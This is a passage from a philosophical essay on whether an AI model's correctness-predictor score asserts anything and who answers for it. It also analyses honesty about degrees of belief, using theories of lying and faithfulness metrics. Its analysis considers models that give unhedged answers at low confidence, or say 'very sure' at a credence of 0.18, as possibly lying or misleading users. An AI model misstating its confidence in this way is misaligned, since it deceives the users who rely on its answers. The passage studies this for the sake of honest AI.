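The models were less consistent about speakers in general. When asked what could be said in various situations, they followed the speaker's beliefs, even when the speaker's evidence pointed the other way. When asked which situations the speaker of a sentence might be in, they included some where, by that same rule, nobody would have said it. In some model families, nearly all of the reasoning mentioned Moore by name. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. This is a reason for caution about the trained case, because a model can describe the requirements of assertion correctly without meeting them in its own output.

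Moore's puzzle also helps with the displayed case, where the answer and the score appear side by side on a screen. If a person said "It's Wyoming, and there's an 82% chance that it isn't", listeners would either be baffled or take "Wyoming" as a guess. The same pairing on a screen isn't baffling, just as it isn't baffling when a forecaster predicts rain while the barometer points to "fair". Readers seem to treat the answer and the score as coming from different sources, so they don't take the score as the model expressing its own doubt. In the relayed case the model states both, but it may be in Robin's position, reading out a figure it has received.

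Robert Brandom, the best-known defender of commitment theories of assertion, holds that to assert something is to commit oneself to justifying it if challenged and to entitle others to rely on it. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) write that people usually expect someone who asserts something to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain the reasons for it, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and retract it if it turns out to be unsupported. A value head can do none of this. If it is run again on the same input, it returns the same 0.18 without giving reasons.

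A chatbot can do all four to some extent, but that may not be enough for it to have commitments of its own. Leighton separates responsiveness to norms, which means adjusting and repairing what one says in ways that keep a conversation on track, from ownership of norms, which means treating one's claims as commitments that one can be held to. On this account, language models have only the first. A model's commitments are also limited by what it can do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) makes this point about AI agents, using the older principle that a promise is defective if the speaker cannot carry it out. For example, if the trained model added "I'll let you know if I find out it's wrong" but had no memory of the conversation and no way to contact the user, it could not keep that promise.

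Timothy Williamson's rule-based theory is that one should assert only what one knows. Rival versions require belief, justification or truth instead. An unhedged "Wyoming" is improper under Williamson's rule if the model was guessing, even if the guess was right.

A rule of this kind binds only those who take part in the practice. Ludwig points out that people who had never heard of chess could move pieces in a pattern that matches a legal game without playing chess. A well-calibrated predictor may similarly match the pattern of a careful speaker without asserting anything. When its numbers are wrong, engineers conclude that it needs refitting, not that it has broken a rule.

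Theories based on shared information also require a speaker to keep track of what the other person already accepts, because asserting the 18% figure means proposing that it become common knowledge in the conversation. The P(IK) head doesn't do this. It returns the same number whether the user knows nothing about the subject or is an expert on it.

### The debate about machine assertion

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements that an entity must meet to be able to assert. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A language model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, because its outputs are only supposed to be probable continuations. Further training for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin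 and Viebahn think that even then the model cannot be sanctioned.

As Williams and Bayne explain, Butlin and Viebahn's account of sanctions requires that listeners keep track of how credible the speaker is, that the speaker be sensitive to this, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when it gives a wrong reading. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its credibility and it adjusts in response, but it has no interests that a bad reputation could harm, and it would be strange to say that it asserts the temperature.

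A correctness predictor meets the requirement of a descriptive function more clearly than most chatbots do, because it is trained only to match the record of right and wrong answers. But it is also very close to the thermometer. When its scores don't match outcomes, developers rescale them with a method such as Platt scaling, and the predictor is no worse off for having been wrong. It therefore fails the requirement that others can sanction it.

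This result also applies to the model's words. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, the model can't be sanctioned either, so neither "Wyoming" nor, in the trained case, "only an 18% chance" is an assertion. Anyone who uses their account to dismiss the readout as a mere instrument must accept the same conclusion about everything the model writes.

Williams and Bayne avoid this all-or-nothing result by making assertion a matter of degree. When a parent asks what a toddler did today and the toddler answers "zoo!", the child may only partly understand the word and have little idea of what other people believe. It would be odd to say either that the child has asserted nothing or that the child has made an assertion in the full adult sense. Williams and Bayne call this kind of answer "proto-assertion", and they put what chatbots do in the same broad category, though chatbots have different strengths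 and weaknesses from toddlers.

Williams and Bayne argue that chatbots partly have many of the relevant features. Besides making apparent claims, chatbots can ask questions, tell stories and quote other people. They may also have states that work somewhat like beliefs. In one experiment that Williams and Bayne cite, researchers found directions in a model's activations that tracked whether statements were true. Shifting the activations along those directions made the model treat false statements as true, and vice versa.

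The self-calibrating thermometer is a difficult case for them because it also has some features of an asserter. They reply that it can't explain or defend its readings, doesn't switch between uses of language and doesn't understand what its outputs mean. If engineers gave it those abilities, the intuition that it asserts nothing would weaken. By this standard, a value head considered alone is, like the thermometer, far from being an asserter, while the chatbot that produces the text is much closer. Their account gives the best grounds in this debate for treating the chatbot's words differently from the value head's number.

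The opposing view in Tiehen, *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), rests on a claim about causation. A theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others. Tiehen's argument runs as follows:

1. Systems that learn only from statistical associations cannot learn what causes what.
2. Language models are systems of this kind.
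3. A theory of mind is a theory about what causes people to act as they do, so language models can't have one.
4. Assertion requires intentions about what the listener will believe and recognise, so it requires a theory of mind.
5. Language models therefore cannot make assertions.

Tiehen uses church records from Murcia, Spain, to illustrate the claim about association. Rain was much more likely after the church had prayed for it. Droughts led people to pray and tended to end in rain, but the correlation alone cannot show whether the pattern is due to droughts or to the power of prayer.

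The argument is weakest where it applies the point about association to language models. They learn from text full of explanations, reports of experiments and advice about what will happen if you do something, which a table of prayers and rainfall lacks. Tiehen largely takes for granted the causal claim, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and acknowledges that other researchers are more optimistic. Tiehen also concedes that the conclusion may not follow if asserting means expressing a belief, since a speaker might express a belief without having the concept of belief.

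Nobody disputes that the predictor lacks intentions about an audience, since it is a function that turns 2,304 numbers into one and has no awareness of a user or of what the user believes. On any account of assertion that requires such intentions, the predictor asserts nothing, whether or not the language model it is attached to does.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, compares chatbots to instruments. On this view, their outputs are literally meaningless, but people treat them as the words of a fictional character and can learn about the world by doing so. We do something similar when we say that a calculator "answers" a question. Mallory also separates what a network represents internally from whether its text means anything, much as a parrot's brain can represent things even if its squawks are meaningless.

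This separation is useful even for people who reject the rest of the theory. A probe could show that a model's activations contain information about its likely errors without showing that the model has asserted anything about them. Williams and Bayne object that Mallory leaves too little difference between a chatbot and a calculator. Their objection seems right for text that can be questioned and revised, but it is much weaker against treating the 0.18 as an instrument reading, because that number is a lot like the one on a calculator's screen.

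### Whether the model speaks through the predictor

The value head asserts nothing by itself, but perhaps the model, or the whole system, asserts the 18% through it, much as a person makes assertions with a larynx. The simplest argument for this is that the value head is part of the system. A user who wants to know what "the AI" thinks of its answer could reasonably look at everything on the screen.

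Whether a readout is the model's assertion depends on how the model uses the predictor, not on whether the predictor is part of the model. A blush is part of the person who blushes and can reveal a great deal, but people don't assert anything by blushing. People who cannot talk can make assertions through a speech synthesiser, even though it isn't part of their body. In the logged and displayed cases, the model doesn't use the predictor at all, so the readout isn't the model's assertion.

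The boundary of the system is also easy to move. A predictor can be attached to the model itself, attached to a retrained copy (as the original P(IK) head was), or built as a separate model that reads only text. An engineer could switch between these designs without changing anything the user sees. If honesty depended on where the predictor is located, moving some weights from one file to another could make a model more honest.

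A better argument starts from how a model produces words. Generated text also comes from a trained layer that reads internal states. The output layer stores a list of weights $\mathbf{u}_t$ for every token $t$. It multiplies them by the final hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ to give each token a score, and then converts the scores to probabilities. If we consider only the tokens "True" and "False", the probability of "True" is

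$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})} = \sigma\big((\mathbf{u}_{\text{True}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{False}})^{\top}\mathbf{h}\big)$$

which has the same form as the formula for a correctness head. The only difference is in how the direction was found. One comes from learning to produce text and the other from learning to predict right answers. If the product of one layer counts as the model's statement, it seems arbitrary to say that the product of the other is only a measurement.

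This parity argument refutes one common reason for dismissing readouts, which is that they come from "just a trained layer". But it also shows that coming from the output layer doesn't make something speech. When the model writes "Wyoming", that layer also gives some probability to "Idaho" and thousands of other tokens, yet the model hasn't told the user "Idaho". Likewise, a P(True) of 0.18 comes from the same layer as the model's words, but it remains unsaid unless something puts it into a reply. The difference between words and readouts must lie in what happens to the layer's output.

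A model's text goes back into the model and a displayed score does not, but this difference isn't enough to make the text an assertion. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) explains that a model generates text by repeatedly adding a token and feeding the growing sequence back into itself. "Wyoming" therefore becomes part of the input from which the model continues. Engineers could also feed the score back at every step without showing it to anyone, and the model would then have more information without having told anyone anything.

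Text and scores can both guide later action, so that role alone doesn't make text an assertion. A model that has answered "Wyoming" can use that answer to name the state's capital, Cheyenne. A product may likewise use a low score to send a question to a larger model, much as a thermostat's reading turns on a boiler, and neither of these processes involves a statement.

Still, it matters whose actions the score guides. Millière and Buckner note that decoding information from activations shows only that the information is present, not that the model relies on it. To show reliance, researchers have to change the activations and observe what happens. In one study, erasing information about singular and plural made a model worse at matching verbs to subjects. Without such a test, the 0.18 could describe the model but play no part in its behavior, like a doctor's estimate of a patient's chances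 of recovery.

A more promising test is whether the output is addressed to anyone. "Wyoming" is a reply to a particular person's question, whereas the score can go to a file, routing software or a screen. Almotahari argues that asserting requires "discursive respect", a disposition to take the other person's conversational goal properly into account and act accordingly, and that current language models don't have it. Even someone who disagrees about the models would have to admit that the predictor lacks it, because the score doesn't vary with the reader's needs and is 0.18 both for someone idly wondering about rodeos and for someone about to print a guidebook.

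The difference is clearest when the user challenges the output. If the user doubts "Wyoming" and asks for a source, the model may defend the answer or withdraw it. If the user instead asks "Why only 18%?", the model in the displayed case has no record of the number and would have to invent an explanation. In the relayed case, it has the number but no information about how the predictor arrived at it. In the trained case, it can discuss its own estimate, although its explanation might also be invented.

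These last two differences are good reasons not to treat a displayed score as the model's assertion, but developers could remove them by building the system differently. If a developer gave the model access to the score, trained it to use the score in reasoning, and let it decide when to mention its doubts, the score would gradually become something the model could use to make its own assertions. The score's origin in a separate layer would then no longer matter much.

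### The developer as speaker

The company might be asserting the 18% even if the model says nothing about it. A person or group (the "principal", in Ludwig's terms) can assert something through a spokesperson (the "proxy"). When a spokesperson for Barack Obama denied that the White House had ordered surveillance of any US citizen, Obama was the one making the denial. Asserting something by proxy requires the principal to authorise the proxy, and the audience to understand the arrangement and know who has been authorised.

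The predictor is more like a signal than a spokesperson in Ludwig's sense, because a spokesperson must be an agent who acts intentionally in that role. Ludwig mentions the sexton who hung a single lantern in the belfry of Boston's North Church to inform Paul Revere that the British were coming by land. The sexton asserted this by means of the lantern, which was itself neither honest nor dishonest. On this view, a company that displays scores asserts something by means of its predictor.

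The sexton knew which way the British were coming, while nobody at the company has ever thought about the rodeo question. The company has in effect installed a sensor in the belfry to light the lantern. This difference does not rule out an assertion by the company, because groups often assert things on which no individual has taken a position. Jennifer Lackey argues in *Group Assertion* that a group can assert something even when none of its members does. Williams and Bayne discuss a similar case, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever the system writes.

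Williams and Bayne do not think this theory works for chatbots in general. An ordinary chatbot writes on all kinds of topics, no human has reviewed its replies, and it is unclear whose statements they would be. Describing the chatbot as merely passing on someone else's words leaves out how much it contributes. If it instead interprets what the principal would want to say, it needs the mental abilities that the theory was meant to avoid requiring.

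Their objections are much weaker against a correctness predictor. It produces only one kind of claim, the company chose the wording, and nobody expects it to be more than a channel. The company can also check the claim before endorsing it. As a claim about calibration, "18% likely to be correct" would be false if the company's tests showed that 60% of answers with that score were right, or if the question was of a kind for which the predictor's scores were no longer calibrated.

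Philosophers still disagree about what group assertion requires. Lackey's account, as Townsend describes it, requires a suitably authorised spokesperson with the right intentions, which the predictor doesn't have. Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, objects that Lackey's account can't separate what a group states from what it implies, and proposes that a group asserts only what it explicitly presents as true. By that standard, the phrase "18% likely to be correct" counts as an assertion, but a small amber icon beside the answer might not, so a company that wanted to avoid responsibility for its scores would have a reason to choose the icon.

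The usual accounts of group assertion don't support treating the combined product as a group that asserts the 18%, with the model and the predictor as its members. Garibay Garcia's *Authority and group assertion* describes the standard view as recognising two kinds of group assertion, one in which people intentionally coordinate and one in which spokespersons represent the group. The model and the predictor fit neither kind, because they have no shared intention to inform anyone and neither has authorised the other. Garibay Garcia rejects the standard view, partly because it doesn't provide necessary conditions, so other kinds of group assertion may be possible. Still, "the product says 18%" is best understood as shorthand for a claim about the company.

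*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* challenges the strategy of passing responsibility to owners, arguing that we can't make sense of our conversations with chatbots unless we attribute the speech acts to the chatbots themselves. If so, we must either broaden our notion of responsibility or conclude that chatbots do not really speak. This is a serious problem for the company's relation to "Wyoming", since users question and correct the chatbot. It is less of a problem for the displayed number, since users can't converse with it.

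### Who is answerable in each case

Someone is answerable for a claim if others can hold them to account when it is wrong. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. That seems too strong for a well-tested instrument, because its record can give people a reason to rely on it even if its maker has gone out of business. But their argument does explain what a user loses when a company displays a score and adds in small print that nobody should rely on it. The company no longer stands behind the score, even though the score may be just as informative as before.

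In the logged case, nobody asserts the 18%, but the company is answerable for letting an unqualified "Wyoming" reach the user despite the evidence in its files. Leighton warns that if people mistake a model's sensitivity to norms for responsibility, developers and deployers could avoid answering for the harm their systems cause. The company would be doing this if it blamed the model for overconfidence while keeping the scores private.

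When the score is displayed, whoever decided to show it and worded the label is responsible for the assertion. This need not be the company that built the model. If a publisher takes an open model, fits its own predictor and prints the scores for its readers, the publisher is asserting the 18%. The company that released the model has made no claim about how reliable this answer is.

The relayed case is more troublesome because the user cannot tell that the figure came from outside the model. "There is only an 18% chance that this is right" looks like the model's own doubt. Ludwig requires the audience to understand the arrangement, and here the user does not, so the company is not asserting the sentence through a proxy, even though its software supplied the number. The company is still responsible for the figure and for the misleading impression of where it came from. It could correct that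 impression by having the model write "a separate predictor gives this an 18% chance". If the model has some freedom in how it uses the score and turns 18% into "I'm fairly sure", it is no longer just repeating the number, and the fault may lie in its wording rather than in the predictor.

In the trained case, the model does not get the figure from a separate component, and its sentence is addressed to the user, who can question it. This makes the sentence the best candidate of the four for a proto-assertion by the model itself. The company is still answerable for having trained the model to make such statements and for checking that they are accurate. But if assertion expresses belief, a sincere "18%" must express some state of the model that amounts to being 18% confident.

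## Conceptual analysis: honesty about degrees of belief

A speaker can express a credence of 0.2 in two ways. "I am 20% sure it's Wyoming" describes the speaker's state of mind. "It's 20% likely to be Wyoming" doesn't mention anyone's state of mind and seems to be about where the hall of fame is. To dispute the first, a listener has to argue that the speaker is more or less sure than that, but they can dispute the second by producing evidence about Wyoming.

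### What "20% likely" asserts

On the traditional view, people believe and assert propositions, which are either true or false. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that they also believe and assert "probabilistic contents". In an interview with Richard Marshall, Moss gives the example "it's unlikely that Jones smokes". Its content is the set of probability assignments that give a low probability to Jones's smoking. The content of "it's 20% likely to be Wyoming" is the set of assignments that give Wyoming a probability of 0.2, and anyone whose credences belong to that set believes it. As Greco explains in *Review of Probabilistic Knowledge, by Sarah Moss*, a speaker who says that it will probably rain asserts the same content that they believe, and listeners who believe the speaker become confident of rain too.

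To believe that snow is likely is just to have a high credence in snow. MacFarlane (2019), in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, distinguishes this from having a belief about objective chances, about how often it snows in similar conditions, about how strongly some body of evidence supports snow, or about anyone's credence.

If Moss is right, a model could honestly say "it's 20% likely" without being able to examine itself. It would need a 20% credence and a way to express it, much as people say "it's raining" without first checking what they believe. Saying "I am 20% sure" requires more, because the speaker has to be right about their own state.

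As a claim about calibration, the label "18% likely to be correct" reports a frequency among past answers, which differs from a claim about one particular answer. MacFarlane retells Moss's example of a rodeo whose organisers know that 60% of the audience climbed the fence instead of paying. This justifies a credence of 0.6 that Elwood, an arbitrary member of the audience, climbed it. Moss denies that the organisers *know* he is 60% likely to have done so, because they can't rule out that he is an exception. Likewise, on Moss's view, a company that knows only how similar answers turned out doesn't know how likely the answer "Wyoming" is to be correct. Greco doubts that Moss can consistently exclude such knowledge, since Moss's account makes it depend on context, and statistics would be enough in some contexts. A company could avoid the dispute by printing "about 18% of answers with this score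 are right".

MacFarlane also objects that only truths can be known. Someone who has tossed a fair coin but not looked at it seems to know that heads is 50% likely. After looking, they will know that it isn't, and these can't both be knowledge if knowledge requires truth. Similarly, anyone who knows that the hall of fame is in Idaho must deny that Wyoming is 18% likely, even if 18% was a sensible credence for the model to have. This is a problem for the claim that credences can be knowledge, but it matters less for honesty, because a speaker is sincere if they have the credence they express, whatever the coin shows.

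### What a hedge does

A word such as "probably" can be part of what a speaker claims, or it can be a hedge, which weakens the speaker's commitment to the claim. In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2020) compare two conversations that contain the sentence "Jane probably left the party". If the question was "Who probably left?", the sentence is about probability, and an objector would reply that Jane is unlikely to have left. If the question was "Who left?", "probably" is a hedge, and an objector would reply that only Jack left. The user with the rodeo question asked which state, so "probably Wyoming" would be a hedged answer about the state rather than a claim about probability.

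Benton and van Elswyk argue that hedges weaken commitment by conveying that the speaker does not know. "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did" sounds fine, while "Jane, I believe, left the party; indeed, I know that she did" sounds odd. In *Hedging in discourse*, van Elswyk develops this into a general account on which a plain declarative sentence signals by default that the speaker knows, and a hedge replaces that signal with a weaker one. In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk argues that a hedge also changes what the listener is entitled to believe and reduces the speaker's responsibility.

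Whether a hedged assertion is still an assertion is unsettled. If people should assert only what they know, then "Wyoming, I guess" must be some other speech act, or every honest guess would break the rule. On that view, the relayed model's sentence, "Wyoming, but there is only an 18% chance that this is right", combines a guess about the state with an assertion about the probability that the guess is right, so its honesty depends almost entirely on the probability.

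### When a flat answer is a lie

Suppose someone is asked the rodeo question and answers "Idaho" without hedging. The answer is right, but a true statement can still be a lie, so whether the speaker is being honest depends on how likely they think the answer is to be right.

The traditional definition of lying requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false, so it is unclear whether someone who merely thinks the statement improbable is lying. In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili describes George, a politician who tells a journalist that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. If George thinks this is 75% likely, he overstates his confidence but does not lie. If he thinks it is 75% likely that there are no such weapons, he seems to be lying, although he doesn't fully believe that his statement is false.

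Thomas Carson proposed two alternative conditions for lying. One requires the liar to believe that the statement is at least probably false. Marsili finds this too narrow, because someone 60% confident that a statement is false also seems to lie by making it. Carson's weaker condition requires only that the speaker does not believe the statement to be true. It therefore counts as liars people who have no opinion and don't care, whose talk philosophers since Harry Frankfurt have classified as bullshit. Marsili instead requires the speaker to be more confident that the statement is false than that it is true.

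Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, objects that a cut-off at 0.5 has little to do with what makes lying wrong. A speaker might have a credence of 0.51 in a claim, and a listener 0.5. If the speaker states the claim without qualification and the listener moves to 0.8, then judged by the speaker's own credence, the listener has gone from almost exactly right to badly overconfident. Krauss therefore replaces the belief condition with a "worse-off requirement", under which a speaker lies only if they expect a listener who trusts them to end up with a less accurate credence.

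Krauss does not commit to a formula for accuracy, but the squared error behind the Brier score gives a simple result. Let $c$ be the speaker's credence, and let the listener's credence move from $q_0$ to $q_1$. The increase in error that the speaker should expect is

$$D = \big[c(1-q_1)^2 + (1-c)q_1^2\big] - \big[c(1-q_0)^2 + (1-c)q_0^2\big] = (q_1 - q_0)(q_1 + q_0 - 2c)$$

If the listener becomes more confident, $D$ is positive whenever $c$ is below the midpoint between $q_0$ and $q_1$. In Krauss's example the midpoint is 0.65, so a speaker with $c = 0.51$ does damage in expectation.

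*Gradual Lies* (Jung, 2026) drops the cut-off and defines the degree of lying as the strength of the assertion minus the strength of the belief. The table applies each condition to the unhedged answer "Idaho", using an assertion strength of 1 for Jung's measure and, for the worse-off requirement, a listener whose degree of belief rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Condition for lying | Credence 0.18 | Credence 0.5 | Credence 0.8 |
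|---|---|---|---|
| Believes it false (traditional) | Lie only if 82% confidence that it is false counts as belief | Not a lie | Not a lie |
| Does not believe it true (Carson's weaker condition) | Lie | Lie | Lie only if 80% confidence falls short of belief |
| More confident that it is false than true (Marsili) | Lie | Not a lie | Not a lie, but may mislead |
| Expects the listener to be worse off (Krauss) | Met, $D = 0.42$ | Met, $D = 0.16$ | Not met, $D = -0.08$ |
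| Degree of lying (Jung) | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Krauss's row depends heavily on the listener. A listener who considers all 50 states equally likely starts at 0.02. If they move to 0.9, the midpoint is 0.46, and a speaker at 0.5 now does no expected damage. If the listener instead moves from 0.8 to 0.9, the midpoint is 0.85, so even a speaker at 0.8 meets the requirement of expected damage. In *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, Benton (2018) uses a case of this second kind against Krauss, since the speaker is trying to tell the truth but counts as blameworthy for the same reason as a liar. Benton also describes a speaker who is certain that a claim is false and states it to someone already certain that it is true. This is clearly a lie, but the listener's credence can't get any worse.

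In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili replies that the 0.51 case is borderline, so it can't count for much against either theory. Marsili then suggests that a lie can be wrong in two ways. All lies break a norm of sincerity, and the breach is more serious the more confident the speaker is that the statement is false. Most lies are also attempts to deceive, and Krauss's expected damage roughly measures how wrong they are as deception. This distinction seems right. Benton's examples show that expected damage is a poor test for lying, but expected damage does explain why an unhedged answer given at 0.5 confidence can harm a user without being a lie.

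Marsili's condition has trouble with questions that have many possible answers. A quiz contestant might assign Idaho a probability of 0.18 and no other state more than 0.05. "Idaho" is then the contestant's best answer, but the condition counts it as a lie because they are 82% confident that it is false. A natural reply is that everyone present knows quiz answers are guesses. People who consult an assistant, however, have usually not agreed to accept guesses. If a model answers "Wyoming" with a credence of 0.18, the case for calling the answer a lie depends on whether the model presents it as information or as a guess.

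### Whether honesty requires volunteering doubt

Van Elswyk's account of plain sentences implies that a speaker who doubts their flat answer must disclose that doubt to be honest. The simplest definition of honesty apparently doesn't require this, as long as the speaker doesn't misstate their credence when asked. But if "Wyoming" signals by default that the speaker knows the answer, then a speaker whose credence is 0.18 misrepresents their position unless they add a hedge. Someone who doesn't answer sends no such signal, so honesty gives them no reason to state their credence.

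Few people are certain of everything they state flatly, so the signal can't require certainty. Moss treats flat claims as loose speech, like "the meeting starts at precisely 3:00". Easwaran (2018), reviewing *Probabilistic Knowledge*, illustrates this with the claim that Paris is the largest city in Europe. Easwaran looked it up in several sources but might still not be able to rule out London. Saying that someone believes the claim conveys that their credences are close enough to certainty for present purposes. On this account, a credence of 0.97 might support a flat "Idaho" in casual conversation but not in a printed guidebook, while a credence of 0.18 is too low for either.

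The duty to express doubt is therefore fairly undemanding. "I'm guessing" is enough at 0.18, and the speaker needs to give a figure only if asked and if they have one. Hedging can also mislead, though usually less seriously. Marsili gives the example of George, who is 75% confident and could say either "certainly" or "perhaps". If "certainly" expresses 1 and "perhaps" expresses 0.5, each is off by 0.25, but people tend to judge the overstatement more harshly because it carries a stronger commitment. Marsili also holds that "perhaps" can weaken a statement so much that it is no longer an assertion and so can't be a lie. A model that put "perhaps" in front of everything would never lie in this sense, but it would mislead users whenever its confidence was high.

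In the displayed case, the model gives an answer without stating its confidence. If "Wyoming" signals knowledge, the printed 18% may keep the user from being misled, but it does not hedge the model's sentence. This would change if the model knew that a reliable score would appear beside each answer and relied on it to convey the doubt. A flat answer would then be more like an entry in a form that has a separate box for confidence. If the user asked "How sure are you?" and the model replied "Very sure" at a credence of 0.18, it would be misstating its credence whatever the screen showed.

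Chatbots commonly come with a general warning that they make mistakes, but the warning doesn't help the user tell answers the model gets right every time from "Wyoming", because it applies equally to both. This weakens the objection that, given such warnings, nobody should take a chatbot's plain sentences as signals of knowledge.

### Faithful uncertainty

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned the match between words and confidence into a measurement. The *decisiveness* of an answer is the probability that a reader would give it judging only by how the response is worded. The model's *confidence* in the answer comes from asking the same question again $k = 20$ times and counting how many of the new answers contradict the original. For a response with one claim $A$, the two formulas are

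$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of contradicting answers}}{k}$$

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - |\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)|$$

Another language model judges the decisiveness and the contradictions. On 100 examples, the resulting confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' labels.

With a P(IK) of about 0.2, about four of the 20 new answers should be "Idaho". The table shows two possibilities for the other 16, where a flat "Wyoming" has a decisiveness of 1 and the sentence that gives Wyoming an 18% chance has a decisiveness of 0.18.

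| The 20 new answers | Confidence in "Wyoming" | Faithfulness of flat "Wyoming" | Faithfulness of "only an 18% chance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Wyoming, 4 Idaho | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 4 Wyoming, 4 Idaho, 12 other states | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

If the model nearly always answers "Wyoming", giving that answer without hedging is more faithful than hedging, even though the answer is wrong and the predictor correctly indicated a likely error. Yona and colleagues intended this, because they want a model's words to match its own confidence. Kadavath and colleagues instead compared confidence with the facts. A model could therefore be trained to state well-calibrated probabilities that do not express its own confidence, at least as measured by repeated sampling.

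Yona and colleagues compare models by conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), an average of faithfulness that gives every level of confidence equal weight. A model that always answers decisively scores 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, the five Gemini and GPT models they tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on two sets of factual questions, and none hedged. Asking the models to express uncertainty raised the best score to 0.70.

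*MetaFaith* (2025) tried to improve prompts by having one model write instructions for another, including descriptions of what it is to be sensitive to one's own uncertainty. These instructions raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 0.60 with a simple prompt to as much as 0.73. The results were worse when the researchers removed the descriptions and left only the advice on hedging. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

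A model can score well above 0.5 even if its decisiveness is independent of its confidence, although *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* describes 0.5 as the score of such a strategy. If a model gave every answer with a decisiveness of 0.5, and its confidence were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the two would be 0.25 and its cMFG would be 0.75. A model that said "maybe" every time would therefore beat all the scores above while telling the user nothing about any particular answer. Plotting decisiveness against confidence gives better evidence. Yona and colleagues did this for two of their best results and found only a weak correlation, with models hedging when they were confident and answering decisively when they weren't.

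### Whether language models have credences

All of this assumes that a model has degrees of belief for its words to match. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who write that a model is 80% confident generally mean it as a literal claim about the model. They consider it plausible that language models have degrees of belief, but find the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that even if models have them, the usual ways of measuring them may be unreliable, so most published claims about a model's confidence could be false.

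Credences can exist without being stored as numbers. Easwaran notes that Bayesians, who describe people as having probabilities for what they believe, would not be troubled if an examination of the brain found no explicit probabilities. The description applies at a higher level, and humans fit it better than rocks do. By the same reasoning, an explicit 0.18 at the output of a value head doesn't show that the model has a credence of 0.18, because a credence also has to fit with the rest of what the system says and does.

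Researchers could try to measure a model's credences in at least four ways:

- **Token probabilities** show how likely the model is to write something, which can differ from how likely it takes it to be true. Asked to name any US state, a model might give "Wyoming" a probability of 0.05 without any doubt that Wyoming is a state. Asking whether a proposed answer is true, as P(True) does, avoids this problem, but the result may depend on how the question is phrased.
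- **Agreement among samples** ignores differences in wording, and a check for contradictions handles the question about any state. But the result depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of zero the model normally repeats itself, and agreement is close to 1 regardless of any doubt.
- **Stated numbers** are the easiest to collect, but they can't serve as the standard for honesty. If a model's credence were simply whatever it stated, it could never misstate it.
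- **Betting-like choices** follow an idea of the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who proposed in the 1920s to infer people's credences from the bets they would accept. A model could earn one point for a right answer, lose $k$ points for a wrong one, and score zero for declining. Answering is worthwhile only if $p > k/(1+k)$, so a model with a credence of 0.18 should decline once the penalty exceeds about 0.22 points. The method assumes that the model is trying to earn points, when it may only have learned a habit of declining certain kinds of question.

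If these measures broadly agreed for a model, and still agreed when researchers reworded the question or changed the stakes, it would be reasonable to attribute a degree of belief to the model. If a model instead answered "Wyoming" in 80% of samples, stated 95% confidence and declined bets that were worth taking at 30% confidence, it would be unclear which figure its words should match. Training it to say "18%" might then make its answers more useful, but nobody could yet tell whether the statement was sincere.

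## Mathematics and controlled tests: whether the predictor reports the model's own belief

A correctness predictor reads the model's internal states, but its training depends only on an answer key. It learns to output how often the model is right, which matches the model's credence only if the model is neither overconfident nor underconfident. Reading internal states therefore doesn't make the predictor a direct measure of credence or remove the need to choose among rival measures.

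### What training on correctness labels produces

Let $h$ be the activations that the predictor reads, and let $Y$ be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Write $\pi = P(Y=1 \mid h)$ for the frequency of right answers among cases with those activations. If the predictor outputs $q$, its expected squared error is

$$\pi(1-q)^2 + (1-\pi)q^2 = (q-\pi)^2 + \pi(1-\pi)$$

The term $\pi(1-\pi)$ does not depend on $q$, so the error is smallest when $q = \pi$. The expected cross-entropy, the loss behind P(IK), and its slope are

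$$L(q) = -\pi\log q - (1-\pi)\log(1-q), \qquad L'(q) = \frac{q-\pi}{q(1-q)}$$

The slope is negative below $\pi$ and positive above it, so cross-entropy also has its minimum at $q = \pi$. The model's credence doesn't appear in either formula.

Real predictors only approximate $\pi$. Two questions rarely produce identical activations, so a predictor has to pool questions whose activations are similar. A score of 0.18 for the rodeo question means roughly that the model is right on 18% of questions with similar activations.

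Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in its answers to a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. If the predictor outputs 0.6, its expected Brier score is $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$. If it outputs 0.9, its expected score is $0.6 \times 0.1^2 + 0.4 \times 0.9^2 = 0.33$, which is worse. The last column of the table shows the score the model would expect based on its own credence.

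| Number reported | Expected Brier score at the true frequency of 60% | Expected Brier score by the model's credence of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

The answer key reflects the true frequency, so training moves the predictor to 0.6. A speaker who wanted a good score and trusted their own credence would report 0.9.

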